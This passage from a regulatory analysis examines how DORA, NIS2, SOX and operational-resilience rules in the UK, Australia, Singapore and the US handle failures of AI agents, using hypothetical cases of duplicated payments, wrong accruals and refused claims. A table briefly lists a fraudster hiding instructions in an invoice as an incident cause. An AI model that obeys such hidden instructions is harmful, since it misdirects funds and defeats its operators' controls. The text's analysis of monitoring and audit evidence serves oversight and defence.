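| The bank tested the agent too little | Process failure: inadequate development, with insufficient software testing as the detail |
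| The developer changed the model without notice | External event: third-party failure |
| A fraudster hid instructions in an invoice | Malicious actions: fraudulent actions |
| An employee approved the batch without reading it | Human error: omission or mistake |

The first row is the agent's own error, which does not fit well under any of the causes named in the form. "Human error: mistake" describes what happened, but the agent is not human. "Software performance" could cover an agent that pays twice, in the ordinary sense of performing poorly, but the form's examples are slow responses, excessive use of resources and inefficient database queries. "Other" is therefore the safer choice, and a bank that selects it must specify the cause in its own words.

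Several rows can apply to the same incident, and the form lets the bank select more than one. This is reasonable, because an agent's error often does harm only when a control also fails. But it means that banks with the same problem could report it under different rows.

### Whether authorities could count agent failures

A supervisor can't count agent-caused incidents from the categories alone. It could search the written descriptions for words such as "agent" or "AI", but it would miss incidents that banks described only as "payment automation" or "software fault". It would also wrongly include others, such as a fraud in which only the attacker used AI.

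Other fields would help a little. Firms must name any third-party provider from which the incident originated, so a supervisor could look for AI developers. But a bank that bought its agent from a small software company might name that company and not the model's developer. If the developer also runs a large cloud business, the supervisor couldn't tell from its name whether a model or a server failed. Firms must also describe the affected software, including its version where available. A careful bank could record the model version there, but the instructions don't specifically mention models.

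DORA allows one report to cover many firms, which could reveal a shared problem such as a faulty model update. Firms can report this way only if they have outsourced their reporting to the same provider, are in the same country under the same supervisor, and have each classified the incident as major. The largest banks can't use this option.

NIS2 has no list of root causes, so the data depend on what information each national form requires. This could be improved without amending the directive, which allows the Commission to prescribe the information and format of notifications and ENISA to issue guidance on what countries include in their quarterly summaries. ENISA could suggest that countries count incidents in which an AI system took the harmful action, but the figures would be reliable only if national forms collected that information.

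One extra field on DORA's incident reporting form would provide most of the information needed to count incidents involving AI systems. It would record whether an AI system took or proposed the action that caused the incident, along with the model and version. The Commission could add the field by amending the implementing regulation, without changing DORA itself. Firms could fairly object that the form is already long and that they would disagree about what counts as an AI system, but the field would still produce better figures than searching reports for words that each firm chooses for itself.

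### Explaining a failure that may not happen again

DORA's final report must describe the sequence of events, the underlying reasons for the incident and the actions to prevent another. Firms may use estimates in the first two reports where they lack accurate data, but the regulation has no such provision for the final one. NIS2 is less strict and requires only a "likely" cause.

An engineer can often find the cause of a failure in conventional software by entering the same data and watching the program fail again. An agent may process the same payment correctly the next time, so the bank has to separate what the agent did from why it did it. The bank can establish what the agent did from its logs, rather than from the agent's own account, if the logs also record what the agent read and what its tools returned.

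To find out why the agent paid twice, the bank can change one condition at a time and compare failure rates. Suppose it suspects the cause was that the payment system didn't confirm the first payment. It runs one test payment 500 times without a confirmation and 500 times with one. The agent pays twice in 14 of the runs without a confirmation and in none of the others. That is good evidence that the missing confirmation contributed, although it doesn't explain why the agent didn't pay twice in the other 486 runs without one.

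It also does not prove that the agent is safe when confirmations arrive. With no failures in 500 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.6% (3 divided by 500, a standard approximation at 95% confidence). At 10,000 payments a day, that would mean about 60 duplicates a day. The bank needs far more runs, or a control that works whatever the agent decides.

This affects another field, in which the bank must give the date and time when it addressed the root cause. The bank can't answer honestly if the cause is the agent's tendency to pay twice and new instructions have only made this rarer. If it has changed the payment system to reject a second payment for the same order, it can report when it made that change, because the missing check was a root cause and the bank can prove that it has fixed it. But if every bank reports only the missing check, the supervisor's data won't show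 the agent's part in the incident, so the written description should include both.

The form also requires less evidence for agents' mistakes than for attacks. According to Springlex's *Annex II Data glossary and instructions for the reporting of major incidents* (2025), a copy of the official instructions, if an incident involved malicious actions, firms must describe the investigation that identified the root cause, but there is no matching instruction for other failures.

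A financial firm that cannot finish its investigation in time must tell its supervisor before the deadline and explain the delay. Under NIS2, an organisation that is still dealing with the incident when the final report is due sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month of ending its response.

### The plan for a single reporting portal

A hospital whose agent erases patient data may have to report the incident to a cybersecurity authority and a data protection authority, on different forms. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single EU portal for these reports as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. ENISA would run the portal, which would forward each report to the right national authorities.

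*The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, explains that the proposal would leave NIS2's reporting thresholds, deadlines and recipients unchanged. It would relax breach reporting under the GDPR, setting a 96-hour deadline and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. Kennedys also found that the proposal didn't specify whether a report counts as delivered when it reaches the portal, or what an organisation should do if the portal fails an hour before the deadline.

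In the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to the portal itself, arguing that it would add complexity, weaken trust between organisations and their national CSIRTs, and collect sensitive information from 27 countries in one place for attackers to target. They wanted ENISA to run only an information website and the EU to align deadlines, forms and definitions.

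The Commission had already answered part of this in a presentation to national officials, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). It described the portal as only a "tool/conduit" and said its design could avoid central storage, making it a less attractive target. This is a fair reply on security, but it doesn't address the governments' stronger point that a portal does little to simplify reporting while the underlying rules differ.

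According to Pisonero Hernández's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*, more than a dozen countries supported a compromise by June, with national entry points that could exchange information. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a similar position. This would replace the EU portal with an entry point in each country and an EU-level information point, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports. The change would matter little to a hospital that operates in one country, but a company that runs the same agent in five countries would lose the main benefit of the Commission's plan unless the national systems work together well.

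None of this is law yet. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts a position, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that the Parliament's political camps still disagreed widely in October. Cornelißen expects the Parliament to decide in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission's version would then allow at least 18 months to build the portal, so organisations could not use it before the second half of 2028.

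The Commission's plan for the portal did not include reports of serious incidents under the AI Act. The design would let the EU add other laws later, at an estimated cost to ENISA of €500,000 each. The Brussels Times' account of the Council's position mentions only cyber and data incidents. On present plans, an agent failure covered by both the AI Act and NIS2 would therefore still need a separate AI Act report.

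Even a portal that carried every report would not change the definitions of what must be reported. If the bank's agent paid 6,000 customers twice, the bank would still have to decide whether the duplicate payments were a major incident under DORA and whether they were a personal data breach under the GDPR. It could decide that only one applied, and the portal would then forward only the report the bank filed.

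## Controls over financial reporting under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

An agent's mistake can put a wrong number in a company's accounts even when it is too small to report as an incident. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) addresses that risk at companies listed in the United States, whatever their industry. A listed furniture maker must therefore control an agent that writes to its ledger, even if neither NIS2 nor DORA covers the company.

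### From a transaction to a signature

Suppose a haulier delivers the company's furniture to shops in March but won't send its $20,000 bill until April. The cost belongs in the accounts for January to March, so the company makes a journal entry, a record that changes two or more accounts by matching amounts. This entry, called an accrual, adds $20,000 to both transport costs and what the company owes. Without it, the company would report $20,000 too much profit for the first quarter and $20,000 too little for the second.

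Since 1977, the Securities Exchange Act has required listed companies to maintain accounting controls and to keep records that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. In 2002, SOX added requirements for a published assessment of the controls and personal certifications from the chief executive and chief financial officer.

| Step | Who is responsible | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
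| Keep accurate records and maintain accounting controls | The company | Securities Exchange Act, section 13(b)(2) |
| Assess the controls every year and publish the result | Management | SOX, section 404(a) |
| Give an independent opinion on the controls | The outside auditor | SOX, section 404(b) |
| Certify each quarterly and annual report | Chief executive and finance chief | SOX, sections 302 and 906 |

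Many smaller companies don't need an auditor's opinion on their controls. Congress exempted those whose publicly held shares are worth less than about $75 million, and in 2020 the SEC extended the exemption to companies with revenue below $100 million if those shares are worth less than $700 million. Newly listed companies can also be exempt for up to five years. Some critics want to reconsider the requirement. In *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, Cunningham (2025) told a House subcommittee that the law improves reporting and gives early warning of problems, and weighed these benefits against its costs. An exempt company must still assess its own controls, but its AI agent may make journal entries under controls that no outsider has tested.

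Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material misstatement and the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. They also accept responsibility for the controls and confirm that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about any serious weaknesses. Section 906 requires a shorter certificate, and an officer who signs it knowing that the report doesn't comply faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the false certification was wilful.

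Neither officer can check every entry, so many companies collect internal certificates from lower-level managers. EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) reports that 44% of surveyed companies ran this process separately from the committee that oversees their disclosures. If the manager responsible for transport costs has doubts about the agent, the people who draft the report may never hear of them.

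### What counts as a material weakness

The most serious finding about a company's controls is a "material weakness", a deficiency or combination of deficiencies that leaves a "reasonable possibility" that the controls will fail to prevent a material misstatement in the accounts or to detect it in time. The definition comes from *AS 2201*, the standard that the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets for auditors giving an opinion on a company's controls.

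A misstatement, like an incident under the SEC's disclosure rule, is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Under US accounting rules, "reasonable possibility" covers anything more likely than remote. If a company has even one material weakness, management can't call the controls effective and the auditor must normally give an adverse opinion on them, even if every figure in the accounts is correct.

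Management must assess the controls against a recognised framework, and the auditor uses the same one. The usual choice in the US is the 2013 framework from COSO, a private body that five accounting and finance associations sponsor. It has five components:

- **Control environment:** who is responsible, and how seriously the company takes control.
- **Risk assessment:** what could make the accounts wrong.
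- **Control activities:** approvals, reconciliations and other checks.
- **Information and communication:** whether the right people get reliable information.
- **Monitoring:** whether the controls keep working.

The components contain 17 principles, such as assessing the risk of fraud and analysing significant changes. None of them depends on a particular technology, so the framework applies to an agent as written.

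### An agent that prepares and posts entries

Suppose the furniture maker has an agent handle its month-end accruals. The agent reads delivery records and purchase orders, works out which bills haven't arrived, prepares the entries and posts most of them itself. SOX doesn't forbid this, but auditors must evaluate how a company initiates, authorises and records the journal entries behind its accounts, so they will have to examine the agent closely.

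#### Separation of duties

Companies normally have one employee prepare an accounting entry and another approve it, so that a mistake or fraud has to get past two people. If an AI agent does both jobs, the company loses that control and needs a replacement.

When a control requires two people, a second agent running on the same model is a weak replacement for the second person. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that one flaw in a shared model can affect every agent that uses it.

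*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, a paper commissioned by COSO (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), suggests separating the right to configure an AI system from the right to approve its output. In the paper's example, an agent reconciles accounts and posts an entry only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the company then checks a sample of entries to confirm that the agent is still accurate.

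The threshold helps only if the agent assigns lower confidence to entries that are wrong. Emett and colleagues warn that generative AI can be "confidently wrong", so the company has to test how often high-confidence entries are mistaken.

An agent can also make it easier for senior managers to override controls. A finance chief who wanted to delay $3 million of costs until the next quarter would once have had to persuade several clerks. If she can edit the agent's instructions, she may only need to add one sentence to them. AS 2201 already requires auditors to evaluate controls over this kind of override. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of coding agents at a financial technology startup, describes a similar weakness in software development. The lead account could approve changes, merge them and alter the protections. This weakness existed without agents, but agents made using the account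 quick and routine.

#### Access

An agent needs its own identity and only the access its task requires. KPMG notes that shared service accounts weaken the audit trail, and *Who Approved This?* recommends that companies give approval credentials only to people wherever a control depends on human judgement.

Combined access rights are a risk here too. If a sales agent can mark furniture as delivered, and an accounting agent records revenue for anything marked as delivered, together they can book a sale that never happened. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* asks companies whether they would detect such a combination across several systems today.

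#### Changes

Emett and colleagues treat an agent's instructions, thresholds and data sources as settings that need version histories and approval. They also want companies to reassess the risk before a supplier's update affects their operations, which they can do only if the supplier announces the update.

SOX gives the company no right to such notice, but the company's auditor may ask what changed. If a supplier's service is part of the company's accounting system, the auditor needs evidence about the supplier's controls too. This is usually a SOC 1 report, in which another auditor examines the supplier's controls that are relevant to its customers' accounts. Suppose the report covers the year to 30 September, the supplier replaces the model in November, and the furniture maker's year ends on 31 December. The report contains no evidence about the model that prepared the final entries. When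 a significant period separates the time the report covers from the year end, AS 2201 requires the auditor to do further work, including asking management about changes at the supplier.

Even a current report on an accounting system may not help much, because it may treat an agent as just another feature. KPMG therefore advises companies to check whether the report's control objectives specifically address agents. A certificate that a supplier governs its AI well is even weaker evidence, since it generally doesn't address the risks in a particular accounting process.

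#### Review

A person's approval is useful only if it involves a separate check. According to Emett and colleagues, a company is relying on the agent if the agent matches entries to documents and a manager approves them using only the agent's output. The company isn't relying on the agent in the same way if an employee repeats the match for all the entries or a sample and records the result.

The distinction determines what evidence the company must keep. When the company relies on the agent, Emett and colleagues expect it to document the instructions, settings and model version, and to keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. A company can't avoid this by adding an "approve" button, because a manager who sees only the agent's summary adds little to the evidence.

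#### Audit evidence

AS 2201 ranks the ways to test a control from weakest to strongest: asking about it, watching it, inspecting documents and performing it again. Asking is never enough by itself, so an auditor can't conclude that a control worked from an agent's own explanation of an entry alone.

Performing a control again is normally the strongest test of it, but rerunning an agent does not show whether its original answer was right. Given the same delivery record, the agent may produce a different accrual even though the first was correct, or it may repeat the same wrong one. The auditor therefore has to calculate the correct accrual independently.

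The company's records must let auditors check the agent's actions. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes keeping evidence from before each action, such as the agent's permission, data sources and limits, and from after it, such as the accounting entry and its reconciliation. If software captures this evidence for every action, auditors can examine all the decisions and rely less on samples, but someone independent must first test whether the record is complete. *Who Approved This?* adds that a record the agent can write itself isn't independent evidence. For example, a note reading "approved by the controller" proves little if the agent could have written it.

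### Why auditors test ordinary software lightly

A conventional program handles the same invoice the same way every time, so an auditor who has seen it block one invoice and accept another learns very little from further examples. AS 2201 therefore generally treats an automated control as lower risk than one that depends on a person, provided the company's IT general controls are effective.

The standard also permits benchmarking, in which an auditor tests an automated control thoroughly once. In later years, the auditor can conclude that the control still works without repeating the test, if the program hasn't changed and the controls over program changes, access and computer operations are still effective.

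AS 2201 justifies benchmarking on the grounds that entirely automated controls don't generally break down through human failure. That reasoning holds only if software behaves consistently when no human is involved. A company might argue that its agent qualifies because it is fully automated, but the agent may accrue one delivery correctly and get the next one wrong, even though nobody has changed it.

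Fixing the model version removes one cause of variation, but the agent still reads different emails and records each month. AS 2201 warns of a simple form of this problem, in which a program for calculating interest may depend on a table of rates. Anything an agent reads can affect its output in the way that table affects the interest calculation.

The standard's other criteria also count against benchmarking an agent. Under them, benchmarking is better suited to controls that an auditor can match to a defined program, in a stable application, with reliable records of when each program was built. AS 2201 separately treats complex controls and significant judgements as reasons to obtain more evidence. Auditors therefore don't need a new rule to justify heavier testing, although no passage expressly excludes agents from benchmarking. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*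 (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the US accountants' institute has also advised auditors to consider how AI differs from standard automation when they assess risk.

The company can check the agent's entries with conventional software, such as a program that rejects duplicates and any entry above $50,000. The auditor can test that program lightly. The program limits the damage from a single mistake, but it won't stop the agent from making hundreds of smaller ones.

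### Two hundred errors in 40,000 entries

Suppose the agent posts 40,000 entries a quarter and gets 0.5% of them wrong, by an average of $20,000. Those 200 errors total $4 million before overstatements and understatements cancel out.

An auditor who randomly samples 25 entries has about an 88% chance of finding no errors, because each entry has a 99.5% chance of being right and 0.995^25 is about 0.88. A larger sample is more likely to include an error, but that likelihood rises slowly with sample size.

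| Entries in the sample | Chance of finding no error |
|---|---|
| 25 | 88% |
| 60 | 74% |
| 150 | 47% |
| 300 | 22% |
| 600 | 5% |

Auditors often test about 25 instances of a control that operates many times a day. If they find no errors, they can be 90% confident only that the error rate is below about 9%, which would still allow some 3,500 wrong entries a quarter. They can use such a sample to detect a control that fails often, but not to establish that an agent is 99.5% accurate. AS 2201 sets no sample size but requires more evidence as the risk rises.

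Sampling posted entries also can't reveal entries that the agent never made. Emett and colleagues illustrate this with a case called "The Vanishing Accrual". A supplier switches from monthly to quarterly bills, and the AI doesn't detect the change and stops recording the monthly cost. Staff find the omission when they compare the month's costs with expected costs. The company then adds alerts for changed billing patterns and has its controller, the head of accounting, review the accrual logic at each month end.

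For accruals, the company has a better test than sampling. Software can check every entry against the actual bill, for example by comparing the agent's March estimate with the haulier's bill when it arrives in April. Over time, this measures the agent's accuracy well, but some bills will arrive after the company has published its accounts.

#### Whether $4 million is material

The effect on profit depends on the direction of the errors. If each is equally likely to raise or lower profit, most of them cancel out, and the typical net effect is $20,000 times the square root of 200, or about $280,000. If the agent has instead overlooked 200 bills for the same reason, every error raises reported profit, and the company overstates it by the full $4 million. Errors with a shared cause are a particular danger with agents, because one misunderstanding can affect thousands of entries.

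Accountants often start with 5% of pre-tax profit as a rough threshold for materiality. For a company that earns $40 million before tax in a quarter, a $4 million overstatement is 10% and probably material. For one that earns $400 million, it is 1% and probably isn't. But even a small error can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

A company whose AI agent makes mistakes has a material weakness only if there is a reasonable possibility that a material error will get past all of its controls. The clerks who used to do the work also made mistakes, and under AS 2201, a control can be effective even if it sometimes fails.

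Suppose managers compare each account with its budget every month and investigate differences above $500,000. They will notice if all $4 million is missing from transport costs, but not if the agent has understated forty accounts by $100,000 each, because no single difference is large enough to investigate. At the smaller company, that gap in the review would probably be a material weakness.

The auditor could find a deficiency even if no errors had happened yet, because under AS 2201, a deficiency depends on what errors the controls could let through. The absence of known mistakes doesn't prove that the controls work, so the auditor has to test them directly.

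### Guidance instead of new rules

COSO released the guidance by Emett and colleagues on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The guidance keeps the five components and 17 principles of COSO's 2013 framework and applies them to eight uses of AI, including processing transactions and running multi-step tasks. Its main advice is to treat AI output as a claim that needs validation. Deloitte regards the guidance as an extension of the framework rather than a rulebook, and advises companies to agree early with their auditors on what evidence will suffice.

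Emett and colleagues also suggest that the meaning of a "control failure" may have to change. A company might set acceptable ranges for accuracy, data leaks and other measures, instead of judging each control as pass or fail. This suits an agent better than expecting perfection. But the company can't set these ranges freely, because an error rate within them could still produce a material misstatement. The furniture maker would have to start with the misstatement it could accept, then work out the number and size of errors it could allow.

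SEC staff have so far preferred reminders to detailed requirements. *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* (Ho) reports remarks that Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, made on 4 June 2026. Dusza thought prescriptive rules would be hard to write while the tools vary so much and change so quickly, and pointed companies to COSO's framework and the SEC's existing guidance. He asked whether managers know which suppliers use AI in services that affect the accounts, whether they can rely on the data the AI uses, and how often they update their risk assessments now that employees at every level can build their own tools.

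On 3 December the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, followed with a statement subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold", as Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports. According to 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), the statement says that management remains responsible for accurate accounts and effective controls when it uses "super intelligence" and can't pass that responsibility to technology suppliers. Management must therefore answer for the agent's entries, which already follows from SOX because section 302 requires the company's own officers to sign.

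The PCAOB has also favoured general principles. According to the SEC text, the PCAOB's 2024 amendments on the use of technology in audits are meant to adapt as technology changes. They emphasise controls over IT and the reliability of electronic information that companies give their auditors. *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026) reports that the PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but to do only part of an auditor's job. AS 2201 doesn't mention AI.

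In June 2026 Financial Executives International, one of COSO's sponsors, released an AI framework specifically for internal control over financial reporting (FEI, 2026). Like COSO's guidance, it isn't law.

### The argument that SOX has six gaps

Alex Li argues that autonomous agents expose six structural gaps in SOX and the standards around it. Li says sections 302 and 404 assume that humans design, operate and monitor controls, that a company can identify who operated each control, and that an auditor can reconstruct the evidence. Li is most concerned about "epistemic opacity". If important figures depend on decisions that nobody can understand or reconstruct, a chief executive's certification may be worth less.

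The wording of AS 2201 gives this argument some support. Auditors must test whether "the person performing the control" has the necessary authority and competence, a test that fits software poorly. The Tennessee Society of CPAs' *Considering Recent COSO Guidance* adds that companies have traditionally applied COSO's framework to controls that are repeatable, traceable and based on defined logic.

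But AS 2201 also covers controls that no person operates, so being software doesn't exempt an agent from the standard. The company can meet the assumption about identity by giving each agent its own account and a named human owner. With good logs, an auditor can reconstruct what the agent read and did, though not fully why.

People's decisions have the same limitation. If an accountant estimates the same accrual again six months later, she may reach a different figure and misremember her original reasons. An earlier version of Li's paper listed deterministic and reproducible control activities among SOX's assumptions. The later version claims only that evidence must be reconstructable, which is easier to defend because SOX has always applied to human judgement.

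Sampath (2026) similarly argues that the officer's "reasonable basis" for signing weakens when a model proposes the entries. That is true if the officer has no evidence about how well the model works. But the chief executive of a large company never knew why each clerk chose each figure, and relied on evidence that the process as a whole worked. That evidence can be better for an agent, because the company can run 10,000 test cases overnight, which it could never do with its clerks.

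An agent that replaces eight clerks could misread a haulier's records in the same way across all their work, whereas eight clerks are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day. The agent may also start working differently when a supplier updates its model. The company therefore needs stronger monitoring and better change records than it had before, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes.

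Existing principles are enough to make the company and its officers responsible for the agent. Li is more persuasive on the evidence needed to support a signature, because one auditor might accept 25 entries as proof that the agent works while another might want 600. Neither AS 2201 nor COSO's guidance specifies which number is enough, and Dusza acknowledged that some of the SEC staff's questions have no definitive answers yet.

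### Harm that leaves the accounts correct

SOX protects people who rely on a company's accounts, but an agent can do serious harm without making the accounts wrong. If a listed hospital group's scheduling agent cancels forty operations, the group loses revenue and its ledger correctly shows the loss. SOX doesn't protect the patients or require the group to have another way of scheduling operations.

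The Act partly covers theft and fraud, because internal control over financial reporting includes preventing or promptly detecting the unauthorised use of a company's assets, but only if that use could have a material effect on the accounts. If the furniture maker's agent sends $30,000 to a fraudster and the company records the loss properly, the accounts are correct and the amount is probably too small to matter to investors.

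A privately owned furniture maker using the same agent, with the same error rate, would normally have no duty under section 404 to assess its controls. Its bank might still ask for audited accounts as a condition of a loan.

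## Service-continuity rules in finance, electricity and health care

Unlike SOX, which protects investors, operational-resilience rules protect the people who rely on a service. Regulators assume that every system will eventually fail, so they require organisations to keep their most important services running during a failure or to restore them before anyone suffers serious harm.

The method has four steps. An organisation names the services that must not fail, sets the longest disruption its customers could tolerate, maps what each service depends on, and tests whether it could stay within the limit in a severe scenario. The UK's financial rules include all four steps. They took effect in March 2022, and firms had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within their limits.

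### How the UK financial rules work

The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority apply these rules to banks, building societies, insurers, payment institutions and some larger investment firms. The FCA defines an "important business service" as one that a firm provides to outside clients and whose disruption could cause them intolerable harm or threaten the financial system. Intolerable harm is harm that clients can't easily recover from, not just inconvenience. A bank's payment service for customers would normally qualify, but its own payroll would not.

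For each of these services, the firm sets an "impact tolerance", the maximum tolerable disruption, measured in time and any other relevant metric. It maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind the service, and tests the service against "severe but plausible" scenarios. The board approves the results. The firm must review them at least once a year and after any material change, such as handing payment repairs to an AI agent.

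The table applies the steps to two agents. The limits are hypothetical, because each firm sets its own.

| Step | Bank whose agent repairs and releases payments | Insurer whose agent decides small claims |
|---|---|---|
| Name the service | Customers' outgoing payments | Home insurance claims |
| Set the tolerance | 24 hours' delay, and 500 payments to wrong accounts | Five working days' delay, and 50 valid claims refused |
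| Map what it depends on | The agent, its model, the hosting company, the payment interface, staff who can repair payments by hand | The agent, its model, policy records, claims staff |
| Test a severe scenario | The model is unavailable for three days at the end of a month | The agent wrongly refuses claims for a week after a storm |

The UK rules cover disruption from any cause, so a bank has to plan for its model supplier going bankrupt as well as for an attack on it. *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises the rules too narrowly, as a duty to withstand disruption from cybersecurity failures.

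### When the agent stops

Suppose the bank's agent repairs 10,000 payments a day. Twelve employees remain from the team that used to do this work, and each can repair 100 a day. If the model becomes unavailable, they will repair 1,200 payments on the first day and leave 8,800 in the queue. The bank will exceed its 24-hour tolerance the next day, even though it has staff who know the job and a written procedure.

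The bank could keep an older program for the simplest repairs, prepare a second model, or have staff handle wages and house purchases first. It has to test whichever fallback it chooses at full volume, and repeat the test over time, because employees lose practice once an agent does most of their work. A manual procedure that works a month after the agent arrives may fail two years later if half the team has left.

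The mapping step can reveal dependencies that nobody chose. In *From AI Regulation to Resilience Practice*, an article for the Business Continuity Institute, Strelczuk notes that AI can sit several layers below the service a business cares about, for example inside a fraud check. He also warns that a recovery time set for a self-hosted system may no longer be achievable once the system depends on an outside model.

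Strelczuk argues that organisations should extend their existing controls to AI rather than build a separate structure, and cites a survey in which 72.5% of organisations already had a resilience programme. His advice is sensible, but the survey only weakly supports his view that there is no capability gap, because a firm can have a resilience programme without ever having tested what happens when its AI agent is wrong.

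### When the agent keeps running

On Christmas Day 2021, Santander UK paid out about £130 million by mistake when it duplicated some 75,000 payments from business customers' accounts. The bank blamed a scheduling problem. No AI agent was involved, but the case shows how a payment service can fail while it is still running. An agent could also duplicate payments, or send them to the wrong accounts.

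The better reading of the UK rules is that such a failure counts as "disruption", though this is open to argument. The FCA's guidance is that firms should consider data integrity when they set impact tolerances, and its list of test scenarios includes the corruption, deletion or manipulation of critical data. Sending a customer's rent to a stranger can also do more harm than paying it a day late. A bank could still argue that "disruption" means an interruption, since impact tolerances must include a length of time.

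The rules don't expressly require an error limit, but they do require any "other relevant metrics", and a bank whose agent can move money would find it hard to justify leaving out misdirected payments. However, a limit on the number of errors can miss intolerable harm to a single client. A bank that stays below 500 wrong payments may still have misdirected one customer's whole income for the month.

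To use an error limit, the bank has to notice errors before it reaches the limit. It could have staff compare a random 1% of payments with customers' original instructions. The sample would include about five of the first 500 wrong payments, whatever the agent's error rate, and the chance that it would include none is below 1%. If the agent misdirects 3% of its 10,000 daily payments, it takes 40 hours to reach 500 wrong payments, so a daily check is fast enough.

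A daily check is far too slow if every payment goes wrong, because at an even pace the agent would reach 500 in 72 minutes. The bank also needs an automatic way to stop the agent, such as a program that pauses it if it sends more than 50 payments in an hour to accounts the customers have never paid before. Strelczuk recommends thresholds that separate a model's ordinary variation from an incident, which matters here because even an agent that is working properly will make some mistakes.

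Wrong refusals of insurance claims are harder to detect than wrong payments. A customer whose rent money disappears will complain within days, but one who is told in a confidently worded letter that her policy excludes storm damage may believe it. The insurer therefore can't rely on complaints and has to recheck a sample of refusals, including ones nobody has challenged.

### Recovering from wrong actions

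Restarting an agent is usually easy, but the bank also has to know which of the agent's recent actions were right. This problem is central to *Frontier and agentic AI*, a late 2026 paper by a Cambridge research initiative and the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), which supervises firms in Dubai's international financial centre. The paper is useful as analysis, but it is not guidance or policy and creates no duties, even for firms in Dubai.

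The paper distinguishes controlling which actions an agent may take from controlling whether those actions produce the intended outcome. To control the outcome, the bank would need to check each payment against what the customer asked for.

The paper also distinguishes restoring a service from "trusted recovery", which means restoring it with confidence in identities, systems, data and transaction records. Suppose the agent handled 4,000 payments between the start of a fault and when staff stopped it. The bank finds that 3,700 were correct, 180 went to the wrong account, and 120 have an unknown status because the agent stopped halfway through them. If the restarted agent retries all 120, it may pay some twice, but if the bank ignores them, some customers' bills will remain unpaid.

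Reconciling those payments could take longer than the 24-hour tolerance, which puts pressure on the bank to restart too early. The bank would do better to process new payments another way while staff reconcile the old ones, but this again requires a fallback with enough capacity.

### Australia, Singapore and US banking guidance

Australia's prudential standard CPS 230, in force since July 2025, binds banks, insurers and pension fund trustees. For each critical operation, a firm must set a maximum period of disruption, a maximum loss of data and minimum service levels while it uses alternative arrangements. The service-level requirement is particularly useful for agents because the bank in the example would have to decide how many payments its twelve employees must be able to repair, rather than just record that the employees are available.

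Australia's CPS 230 treats payments and insurance claims as critical operations unless a firm can justify doing otherwise. It also requires firms to identify, record and address near misses. For example, if a manager at an Australian bank stops an agent's batch of 50,000 duplicate payments, the bank must record the event. The EU's DORA has no category for such an event.

Singapore requires banks to keep unscheduled downtime of each critical system to no more than four hours in any 12 months, and to be able to restore such a system within four hours. If a payment agent is part of a critical system, a model supplier's usual promise of 99.9% availability is not enough, because it allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. The downtime limit doesn't cover wrong payments made by an agent that is still running.

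In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover AI agents as well as generative AI. The guidelines would have firms keep an inventory of their AI and judge each use by its impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when assessing the firm's risk.

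US bank regulators use a similar idea, "tolerance for disruption", in a 2020 paper on sound practices for the largest banks. The paper creates no new requirements. The binding US rule on notifying regulators of serious computer incidents applies more widely, but it covers what a bank does after a failure and sets no limit on how long customers can be left waiting.

| Country | Main limit | Status |
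|---|---|---|
| UK | Time and other relevant metrics, which the firm chooses | Binding |
| Australia | Time, data loss and minimum service levels, which the firm chooses | Binding |
| Singapore | Four hours of unscheduled downtime in 12 months for each critical system | Binding |
| United States | Tolerance for disruption, which the bank chooses | Guidance for the largest banks |

### US model-risk guidance leaves agents out

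US banks have long had separate guidance on the risk that a model gives wrong results. Federal regulators replaced the 2011 version on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), one regulator's bulletin announcing the change, states that generative and agentic AI models are "not within the scope" of the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

The guidance may still cover parts of a system that uses an agent. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A conventional program that scores payments for fraud fits this definition. If an agent uses that score to decide whether to release a payment, the guidance covers the scoring program but not the agent's decision.

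American Banker's opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes a largely fair argument that bankers must sort out agentic AI for themselves. The guidance's exclusion of agentic AI doesn't exempt agents from other law, and federal safety standards still require banks to have adequate internal controls. According to a footnote in the guidance, quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a bank's own risk management should also guide the controls for systems outside the guidance's scope.

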